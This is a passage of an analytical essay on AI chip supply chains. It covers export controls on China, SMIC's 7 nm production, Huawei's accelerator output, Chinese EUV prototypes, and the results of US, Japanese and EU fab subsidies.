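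Researchers began to study chips as part of AI policy in the late 2010s. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang argued that discussions of AI had neglected hardware, and examined how chip supply chains might affect AI's future. In 2020 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann. It argued that advanced AI needed leading-edge chips, and that export controls were possible because the United States and a few other democracies dominated the supply of those chips. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Khan proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly restrict sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China.

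All three governments had imposed such controls by the end of 2023. These authors therefore connected all the parts of the problem before the main American rules of October 2022, though not long before. The Dutch had already held back the EUV machine, and Huawei had lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020. Khan later worked on technology policy at the White House, so his proposal may have influenced the policy as well as anticipating it.

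There was less warning about packaging. In 2005 the Defense Science Board described it mainly as work that American companies had begun moving abroad in the 1960s and 1970s for cheap labour. Few accelerators needed CoWoS until a decade later, and the shortage began only in 2023.

### Should governments have acted sooner?

VerWey thinks trying to protect EUV early would have been a mistake. A government can help a new technology most while it is still in the laboratory, but at that stage nobody knows whether it will work or matter for security. Restrictions would have kept out foreign researchers whose help the project needed. They would also have hurt Intel, which wanted the machine from whichever company could finish it first.

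The restrictions that Washington did impose support this argument. Washington kept Japanese companies out of the American consortium, and the consortium's former head later wrote that their exclusion had prevented strong competition in EUV. This attempt to protect American industry may therefore have contributed to ASML's monopoly.

VerWey is less convincing about ASML's promise to use American components. He argues that the promise guaranteed enough American content to bring EUV machines under US export controls. But the Commerce Department found that the machines fell short of the 25 percent threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

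He also suggests that officials could recognise an important technology sooner by looking for fast growth in publications, researchers and investment. One sign is total investment of more than $100 million. EUV met that threshold in 1992, but X-ray lithography would have met it too. Semiconductor Digest reported around 1997 that companies and governments had spent about $1 billion on X-ray lithography over 15 years, four times the planned budget of the EUV consortium. Investment can indicate which technologies the industry takes seriously, but in this case it would have led officials to favour X-ray lithography, which lost to EUV.

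The case that governments ignored clear warnings is stronger for chip manufacturing. In *Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), the Defense Science Board judged the American military's dependence on foreign chips to be modest. By 2005 it considered the problem serious. The Pentagon had just hired IBM as its only secure supplier of leading-edge chips, and the board called such contracts a temporary measure. In 2006 Erwin wrote in *Global industrial trends spell doom for defense* that the military seemed to be overlooking its own advisers' predictions.

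IBM then handed its fabs to GlobalFoundries, which gave up on 7 nm in August 2018. Thirteen years after the board's report, the Pentagon still depended on one company. That October, the Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) warned that the Pentagon was at very high risk of losing this supplier and had no plan to replace it.

The concentration of foundries in Asia was already measurable in 2005, so these warnings didn't depend on guessing which technology would win. The board had also proposed specific responses, including a national effort to counter the tax breaks and subsidies that drew fabs abroad. So VerWey seems right about EUV in the 1990s, but the critics have a good case about chip manufacturing from about 2005.

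It's less clear that acting on the warnings would have prevented today's concentration. Earlier government spending had mixed results. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's largest chip research programme of the 1980s produced no major technical advances, though it did encourage companies to invest in long-term research. The military also bought only 1 to 2 percent of the world's chips, and its greatest unmet need was a secure source of custom designs in small batches. A fab built for those orders would have been far too small to compete with TSMC.

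## How far has China got in making AI chips without foreign suppliers?

China's government is trying to replace foreign suppliers at almost every step, and it has far more demand to support that effort than the Pentagon ever had. By late 2026, Chinese companies could design AI accelerators, make their logic chips and produce some HBM, but they still relied heavily on foreign machines. There was no sign of a Chinese lithography machine making advanced chips in volume.

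A prototype is much easier to build than a product that works reliably in a fab, and even a reliable product may cost too much to compete. The table gives the furthest stage that Chinese companies have reached at each step.

| Step | Furthest stage by late 2026 | Compared with the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | Volume production at 7 nm | Half the transistor density of TSMC's 3 nm, and more expensive than TSMC's closest equivalent |
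| Ordinary DRAM | Volume production, at a profit | About three generations behind |
| HBM | Early volume production | About two generations behind |
| 193 nm DUV machines | Announced, with no sign of use in mass production | ASML and Nikon have sold them for about 20 years |
| EUV machines | Prototype | ASML sells dozens a year |

### SMIC's 7 nm chips

SMIC began shipping 7 nm chips in about 2022. It makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on N+3, the third version of its process. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open the processor and measured it under an electron microscope. They found 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than on TSMC's N6, a late version of TSMC's 7 nm process that uses some EUV.

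SMIC reached this density with immersion machines and extensive multiple patterning. The finest wires in the Kirin chip repeat every 32.5 nm, which is a half-pitch of about 16 nm. A single immersion exposure can print a half-pitch of about 40 nm, and double patterning can reach about 20 nm, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning. TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning for its finest wires. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC's N+3 process costs more than N6 and is harder to control.

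Huawei's phone chip performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core is 20 percent faster at whole-number arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, but most of Apple's advantage in power use would be hard to match on a 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that SMIC's N+3 process falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

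SMIC doesn't publish its yield. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* reports that a TechInsights analyst expected significant problems because of the quadruple patterning. Epoch AI assumed that 70 percent of the 137 mm² phone processors have no defects. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800 mm² AI chips would have none.

Huawei seems to have designed its newest accelerator around this problem. The Ascend 910C, its best accelerator in 2025, joins two logic chips of about 665 mm² each, while the new Ascend 950 joins two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes, 35 percent of the smaller chips would be free of defects, compared with 18 percent of the larger ones. Many of the 910C's logic chips reportedly came from TSMC, whose chips have far fewer defects. In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through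 another company, Sophgo, despite the American ban.

### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected this to be enough for Huawei's accelerators. For the industry as a whole, however, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate limit than chip design in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*.

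A rough calculation suggests that both could be right. A wafer fits about 140 chips of 400 mm². If 35 percent of them work, one wafer supplies enough logic for 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million of these in 2026, which would take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 percent of the forecast capacity. Even with a yield of 10 percent, Huawei would need only about a fifth of that capacity. But SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone processors and chips for other AI designers, who may get much less than they want.

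SMIC's financial results show strong demand but provide little information about AI accelerators. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that it was raising prices. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8 percent of it from China. But *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that the AI-related products that did better than SMIC expected were power-management, controller and speciality memory chips. Most of these can be made with older processes.

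SMIC may not remain China's only source of 7 nm chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong. Huawei is also building its own fabs. American controls that name particular companies will work less well if several Chinese companies know how to make advanced chips.

### Stacking chips instead of shrinking them

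Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre with its next process, N+4. That would match TSMC's 5 nm process, which entered production in 2020, but more layers would need quadruple patterning. The following process, N+5, could reach 164 million if SMIC moved the power wiring to the back of the chip. These are estimates of what is physically possible, and SMIC has not shown that it can make chips with either process at a reasonable yield.

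Huawei therefore plans to stack one layer of logic on another, a design it calls LogicFolding. Signals can cross between the layers through very short copper connections, so they travel a shorter distance than they would across one large chip. Huawei says a phone processor due in 2026, with part of its logic stacked this way, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre of its footprint than the previous one.

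Phone chips are easier to stack because they are small and produce little heat. If a manufacturer joined two untested phone chips with a 70 percent yield, about half the pairs would work. At the same defect rate, only about 1 percent of pairs of 800 mm² chips would work. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend AI chip until 2030, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic made on a much denser TSMC process in 2028.

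China has some advantages in this kind of work. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way for its storage chips. The export controls also don't cover most of the bonding machines, so Huawei's partners can buy them from Europe.

### CXMT's memory

CXMT had about 9 percent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it sells to demanding customers. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some versions of the phone with the Kirin 9030 and Samsung memory in others. The CXMT chips were about as dense as those other companies make on the 1z process. Samsung's HBM4 uses the 1c process, which is three generations newer.

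DRAM prices are so extraordinarily high that CXMT's gross margin of nearly 90 percent doesn't prove its costs are competitive. The next glut will be a better test. Qimonda's failure after the 2008 glut showed how quickly a memory maker with high costs can run out of money, though CXMT could probably count on government support for longer.

HBM is a much smaller part of CXMT's business. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates CXMT's HBM capacity at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM is two generations behind the leaders and that CXMT is probably making eight-layer stacks rather than twelve-layer ones. XMC, a smaller Chinese company, also makes some HBM.

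### Chinese lithography machines

If ASML's machines in China stopped working, SMIC and CXMT would have no proven domestic replacement. A few years ago, Chinese developers announced a lithography machine that uses a 193 nm argon fluoride laser. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, has not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

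Forecasts for immersion machines vary. Xiang Ligang, head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Zhang that China's lithography industry would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field, rejects estimates that China could make the restricted immersion machines by 2030, mainly because building a good machine isn't enough to get it into advanced fabs.

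China is further behind in EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The team used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand.

In October 2026 a different group, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source. According to company figures reported in HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), a 1,000-watt laser vaporises the target, and slightly more than 2 percent of the laser's energy comes out as EUV light, for an output above 15 watts. The company also says the source can run for 100 hours without a break and that 90 percent of its parts are Chinese. EconoTimes could not confirm that the machine on display was the model these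 figures describe (*Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026).

In 2018, ASML used 250-watt sources, enough for about 125 wafers an hour. If speed rises in proportion to power, 15 watts would allow between seven and eight wafers an hour. *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026) reports that ASML is now working on a 1,000-watt source. Langdao would also need suppliers for the mirrors, the wafer stage and the other parts of a complete machine, all built to work with its source.

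Ahn said that Esol, a South Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment, could also truthfully claim to have produced EUV light and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial chipmaking. He suspected that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls were useless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results and attract more money. Both explanations are plausible, though the prototypes may still be real technical progress.

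### Did an ASML machine reach China?

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had confronted ASML about a possible EUV machine in China (Chen, 2026, *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly among those concerned. ASML categorically denied shipping any EUV machine to China, or any component designed specifically for one.

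*How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) explains that many in the industry doubted the story for practical reasons. An EUV machine fills several cargo planes and needs specialists to install, calibrate and maintain it. ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, not a resale by someone else, but a customer would have had trouble hiding the loss from ASML, whose engineers service the machines regularly. Single parts would be much easier to move, and Reuters' account of the Shenzhen prototype suggests that some older parts did reach China.

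### Why forecasts of Chinese EUV differ by a decade

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Chinese government target, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| December 2025 | People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips by about 2030 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Advanced Chinese lithography machines after 2030 |
| October 2026 | Langdao Silex staff | Mass production of the light source between 2029 and 2031 |
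| October 2026 | Experts cited by Jo | Doubtful that China will have a viable machine before 2036 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The Chinese target is to make working chips, which a slow and unreliable machine could do. Langdao's estimate covers one component. The Korean experts consider when a fab could use a complete machine commercially, which is a much higher standard.

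China's government might accept an EUV machine that is too slow for any commercial foundry to buy. A machine running nonstop at 7.5 wafers an hour could make 5,400 exposures a month, enough for 540 finished wafers if each needed ten EUV layers. This is far too few for a business like TSMC's but could supply some chips for research or the military.

Forecasters also disagree about how much ASML's history applies to China. ASML took nine years to go from its first pre-production EUV machine in 2010 to phones with EUV-made chips. At the same pace, China would go from its Shenzhen prototype to that stage by 2034. China could be faster because it knows which approach works and has hired people who helped develop it. It could also be slower because ASML's 2010 machine was further along than the Shenzhen prototype, and ASML had help from Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer. Forecasts of a first working chip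 around 2030 and a competitive machine in the mid-2030s could both be right.

### Huawei's output in 2026

For the next few years, China's supply of AI compute will depend more on memory than on EUV lithography. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 accelerator production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
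| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower DRAM than HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |
| Total | 1,500,000 | |

The total is nearly double Huawei's 2025 output of about 800,000 and is consistent with the company's reported plans. The breakdown is less certain. Epoch AI estimated smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung's products, and it calls that estimate highly speculative.

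The two versions of the Ascend 950 use the same logic chips, but the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT's delivers 4. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading a user's request, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic, and the 950DT for producing the answer, when the accelerator has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. This lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for the work that needs it most.

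Epoch AI compares companies by measuring each accelerator's peak arithmetic speed against that of the H100, an Nvidia model from 2022. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators equal 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million that Nvidia will make equal 23 million. By this measure, Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap wider.

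About two thirds of Huawei's units use memory that could have come from Chinese companies. Together, these units have roughly the computing power of 500,000 H100s, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. That total is the best available measure of how much AI compute China can make without buying foreign chips, although SMIC and CXMT still use foreign machines to make the parts.

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output that year. Accelerators like the 950PR would add to that. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, far below the nearly 100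 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

Huawei looks better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Huawei price is a guess. The revenue forecast in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* works out to an average of $8,000 for each of 1.5 million accelerators, although Huawei keeps some for its own data centres. Even if the price is low, manufacturing costs may not be, since Huawei or the state could be absorbing losses.

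### What Chinese AI developers can do with it

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images of its cooling equipment and other evidence that it had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s after a third building opened in August 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

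The Horinger site holds less than a tenth of Huawei's estimated 2026 accelerator output, so Huawei could fill a much bigger site. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker accelerators by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in one Nvidia rack, but data moving between distant accelerators has to pass through shared connections that can become congested.

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's accelerators but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It still plans a large order of Huawei's Ascend chips for a data centre of about one gigawatt, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

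Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The Chinese government has added to this demand by telling technology companies to use Nvidia's hardware only in their overseas operations.

### Do tighter controls delay or hasten substitution?

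ASML says a ban on its immersion machines would speed up Chinese development. As long as Chinese fabs can buy from ASML, domestic machines have to compete with ones that already work. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers and money for research. ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, though the argument may still be correct.

@lithos_graphein shares the MATCH Act's aim of holding back Chinese chipmaking but makes a more detailed case against the act. The engineer argues that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's, yet even Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs, so a Chinese start-up would have little chance. On this view, continued sales of some ASML machines deny Chinese toolmakers a market. If ASML had to stop servicing the roughly 350 immersion machines in China, the Shanghai toolmaker Aishengna could take over the work and take machines apart.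 It could also collect operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that even the fabs can't see.

This argument depends on Chinese fabs continuing to choose their own machines, but the government has already steered companies away from Nvidia and could do the same with ASML. The data would also be less useful if, as some supporters of the bill expect, the machines broke down within a year without ASML's help.

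Supporters of controls care most about how much compute China has in the next few years. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, since an H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100 and three million is more than three times Huawei's output. The Council also claims that Huawei wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That now looks much too pessimistic about Huawei, since a thirteenfold increase would be enough on Epoch AI's 2026 figures.

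CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that Washington's export controls were always aimed at AI and only incidentally at chips. If so, they could succeed for some years even while Chinese toolmakers improve. Some Chinese industry observers unintentionally strengthened this case when they told Ma that China's switch to domestic suppliers is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls. That would mean that selling to China no longer slows the switch.

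Strong evidence shows that export controls reduce China's current chip output. Huawei had to design one version of its main accelerator around slower memory, and it can't meet demand. The controls' effect on Chinese toolmakers is much less clear. After the United States cut Huawei off from American design software, Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities built their own, and Huawei has since shipped several phone processors designed without the American software. This supports ASML's argument that controls push China to develop its own tools.

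Machines for bonding chips together are mostly free of export controls. At Besi, the leading Dutch maker, the share of sales going to China rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Chinese buyers evidently still prefer a proven foreign machine when they can get one. But continued foreign sales did not stop the Chinese toolmaker Naura from introducing its own bonding machine in March 2026.

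A fairer test would compare many types of equipment. If controls speed up the switch to Chinese equipment, Chinese toolmakers should gain market share faster in the types that the US restricted in 2022 than in similar types that it did not restrict. Researchers would have to account for state subsidies, which probably went to the restricted types first, and for fabs that bought Chinese machines because they feared future controls.

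Developments in lithography could settle part of the argument. If Chinese fabs began using domestic immersion machines for volume production while ASML was still selling to them, the engineer would be wrong about the effect of continued sales. If the MATCH Act passed and ASML's engineers left, the output of SMIC's 7 nm lines over the following year would show how much the fabs depend on them. A steep fall would support the bill's sponsors, at least in the short run. If output held steady and Aishengna brought out a working immersion machine within a few years, ASML and the engineer would have been right.

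## Have subsidies elsewhere spread production out?

China subsidises its chipmakers because other governments can cut off its supplies. The United States, Japan and the European Union subsidise new fabs largely because a war, a blockade or an earthquake could cut them off from Taiwan. Their programmes have begun to reduce dependence on Taiwan by moving advanced production to new countries. Dependence on TSMC has hardly changed, because most of the new fabs belong to it.

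### What governments promised and what companies built

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided $39 billion for chip factories and a tax credit worth 25 percent of what companies invested in them. The EU's Chips Act took effect in September 2023, and Japan has approved separate grants for individual projects since 2021. The table compares the main logic projects. The wafer figures are plans for full production, not current output.

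| Project | Public grants | Original plan | Latest schedule | Planned wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | $6.6 billion for three fabs | Production in 2024 | 4 nm chips since late 2024 | Over 50,000 with the second fab |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | Included above | 3 nm chips in 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | Included above |
| Samsung, Texas | $4.7 billion | Late 2024 | Start brought forward to serve Tesla | – |
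| Intel, Ohio | Part of $7.9 billion for four states | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 (as of February 2025) | – |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, first fab | Up to ¥476 billion | Late 2024 | Older types of chip since late 2024 | 55,000 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, second fab | Up to ¥732 billion | 6 nm chips in 2027 | 3 nm chips in 2028 | – |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | About ¥1.7 trillion by 2025 | 2 nm chips in 2027 | Same, with prototypes since July 2025 | About 25,000 |
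| TSMC, Dresden | €5 billion | Late 2027 | Under construction | 40,000 |
| Intel, Magdeburg | €9.9 billion promised | 2027 | Cancelled in July 2025 | – |

Even the largest of these projects is small compared with Taiwan's capacity. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of the eight-inch wafer the OECD uses as its unit, so 50,000 a month in Arizona equals about 112,000 in OECD units. That is 7 percent of the sub-20 nm logic capacity the OECD counted in Taiwan in September 2025.

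### How the Arizona plan grew

TSMC (2022) promised 4 nm chips from Arizona in 2024 and 3 nm chips in 2026. It met the first date and will miss the second by about a year. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* reports that the first fab took nearly five years to reach production, compared with about two in Taiwan. The five-year figure is roughly right if counted from TSMC's announcement in May 2020, but construction began only in 2021.

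TSMC says its planned investment has risen from $12 billion to $265 billion. The grants are worth only 2.5 percent of that. The tax credit is worth more, up to $16 billion at a 25 percent rate on the $65 billion that TSMC had promised when the government settled its grants in 2024. In 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

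Tariffs added pressure. A January 2026 trade deal between Taiwan and the United States lets Taiwanese chipmakers that build American fabs import a certain quantity of chips without paying new duties. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's latest $100 billion investment to that deal. The investment is meant to bring the total to 12 factories for chips and packaging. TSMC itself stressed demand from American customers, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he had no firm schedule for the new investment because it depended on the market.

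It is hard to say how much the CHIPS Act achieved on its own, because TSMC announced $200 billion of the $265 billion after securing its grants, during an AI boom and under the threat of tariffs.

### A new place but the same firm

In December 2026 TSMC still makes all its 3 nm and 2 nm chips in Taiwan. In Arizona it makes 4 nm chips, which Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use. The 3 nm node will be the first to spread beyond Taiwan while it is still close to the leading edge. Production is due to start in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Kumamoto in 2028. But 张 reports that TSMC will also open two more 3 nm fabs in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, in 2027 and 2028.

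TSMC expects Arizona to have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2 nm and below once the site is complete. Wei didn't give a date when an analyst asked for one in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported a target of 2030 for the third to sixth fabs. However, TSMC promises only that the third will reach volume production by the end of the decade, and Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) put the end of construction beyond 2030 even before the latest expansion. So 30 percent looks like an upper limit for 2030, and the share could be much lower.

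To see how this would affect the concentration index, suppose TSMC makes 90 percent of all chips at 2 nm and below, Samsung makes 5 percent in South Korea, and Intel makes 5 percent in the United States.

| Case | HHI by country | HHI by firm |
|---|---|---|
| All of TSMC's production in Taiwan, as now | 8,150 | 8,150 |
| 10 percent of TSMC's production in Arizona | 6,782 | 8,150 |
| 30 percent of TSMC's production in Arizona | 5,018 | 8,150 |
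| Samsung takes a further 10 percent of the market from TSMC and makes those chips in Texas | 6,650 | 6,650 |

If TSMC completed its whole Arizona plan, the country index would fall by more than a third but remain far above the 1,800-point threshold for high concentration. The firm index wouldn't change, because both indexes fall only when customers order from a different company.

Published figures often don't distinguish between the two measures. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world foundry market at more than 78 percent. This figure probably counts companies by nationality, since TSMC's and UMC's shares of foundry revenue add up to 76 percent and smaller Taiwanese foundries would account for the rest. If so, it includes every chip that TSMC makes in Phoenix.

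Dependence on TSMC may even be growing. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply-chain sources were struck by how openly TSMC asserted its bargaining power at its October results. Wei said then that TSMC was considering sites in Texas and discussing a partnership with Musk's Terafab project. He said several arrangements were possible, but TSMC would have to run the factory.

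### Where an Arizona-made AI chip goes next

Finished wafers of Blackwell chips from Phoenix must still go through several steps to become usable accelerators, and most of these steps take place in Asia.

| Step | Where in late 2026 | American capacity on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Making the logic chip | Arizona | Already in production |
| Making and stacking HBM | Mostly South Korea, with Micron's in Japan and Taiwan | Micron fab in Idaho from 2027, SK Hynix stacking plant in Indiana from 2028 |
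| Making the substrate | Mostly Japan and Taiwan | Little |
| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan | TSMC and Amkor plants in Arizona from about 2028 |
| Building servers | Taiwan, Mexico and Texas | Nvidia's contractors are expanding in Texas |

The logic chip therefore crosses the Pacific to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it to Korean memory, and then crosses back. TSMC only began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and its packaging capacity in Taiwan is growing much faster. In Chiayi county, sugarcane fields are becoming one of the world's largest packaging sites (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*).

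This limits what the Arizona fab can do in a crisis. The number of accelerators a country can make is set by its scarcest input:

accelerators = the smallest of (sets of logic chips, sets of HBM, packaging slots)

If a blockade closed Taiwan's packaging plants, factories in Arizona could keep making logic chips, but Nvidia would have almost nowhere to get them packaged. Intel packages chips in New Mexico, but it uses its own technology, so a chip designed for CoWoS has to be redesigned before Intel can package it.

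Much of Arizona's output isn't for AI. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar. At 500 chips per wafer, that would take about 17,000 wafers a month, though smaller watch chips would need fewer.

### Paying for a second firm

Supporting Intel is the main American attempt to reduce dependence on TSMC as a company. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of promised support into Intel shares, a stake of almost 10 percent. Unpaid CHIPS Act grants supplied $5.7 billion, and the rest came from a programme for secure military chips. The government also received the right to buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel's share of its foundry business fell below 51 percent. This discourages Intel from selling control of the only American business that can make leading-edge logic chips.

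The conversion gave Intel cash sooner but removed most of the construction targets attached to the grants. It also couldn't supply customers, which Intel lacks most. When an analyst asked Wei about Intel in January, he replied that money doesn't decide this competition. A designer needs two or three years to prepare a product for a new process and another year or two to raise production. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Intel's tiny revenue from outside customers is consistent with his view.

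Samsung's Texas fab had the same trouble. The company planned to open it in 2024 but slowed the work because it had too few orders. The US government cut its proposed grant from $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion when Samsung scaled back its investment. Tesla's contract in July 2025 revived the project by giving Samsung a reason to fill the building that the subsidy had helped pay for.

Rapidus is the most ambitious of these projects. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 to make 2 nm chips with technology from IBM. Japan had not made chips close to the leading edge for well over a decade. In November 2025 the government set out plans to raise its total support to about ¥2.9 trillion, or nearly $19 billion. If Rapidus succeeds, it will reduce dependence on both Taiwan and TSMC.

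Rapidus's small planned output, however, would make its development cost per wafer high. With the development costs in the earlier invented example, a foundry making 25,000 wafers a month would have to recover about $6,700 on each, compared with about $930 for one making 180,000. IBM's help reduces Rapidus's development costs, and the company plans to charge for fast delivery of small orders. But without more volume or continued state support, it will struggle to match TSMC's prices.

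### Europe's 20 percent goal

The EU wants to make 20 percent of the world's chips by value in 2030. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported in April 2025 that the European Commission's forecast was 11.7 percent, up from 9.8 percent in 2022. The Commission controlled €4.5 billion of the roughly €86 billion it expected governments and companies to spend, so it had little power to direct the rest.

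Intel's Magdeburg project was the EU's best chance of a large new leading-edge site, but it failed because Intel ran short of money and customers. The Dresden fab, which TSMC owns with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, will make older types of chip for cars and industry. It should help European carmakers, which have lost money to shortages of cheap chips, but it would do almost nothing for AI. Even if the EU met its target, which looks unlikely, it could still lack access to AI accelerators, because the target measures its share of all chips.

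### South Korea and Taiwan protect their lead

South Korea and Taiwan subsidise their own firms at home, which tends to preserve concentration by both measures. South Korea raised its tax credit for large chipmakers' investments from 15 to 20 percent in 2025 and offers them cheap loans. Taiwan lets companies deduct 25 percent of qualifying research spending and 5 percent of spending on advanced machines from their taxes. Taiwan also limits how soon TSMC can take its newest processes abroad.

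Over the next few years, TSMC plans to build 13 new chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas. That is a larger overseas share than it has ever had, but most of its growth will still be in Taiwan. Wei has explained that TSMC can expand most easily next to its existing fabs.

### Why nobody has funded a second EUV maker

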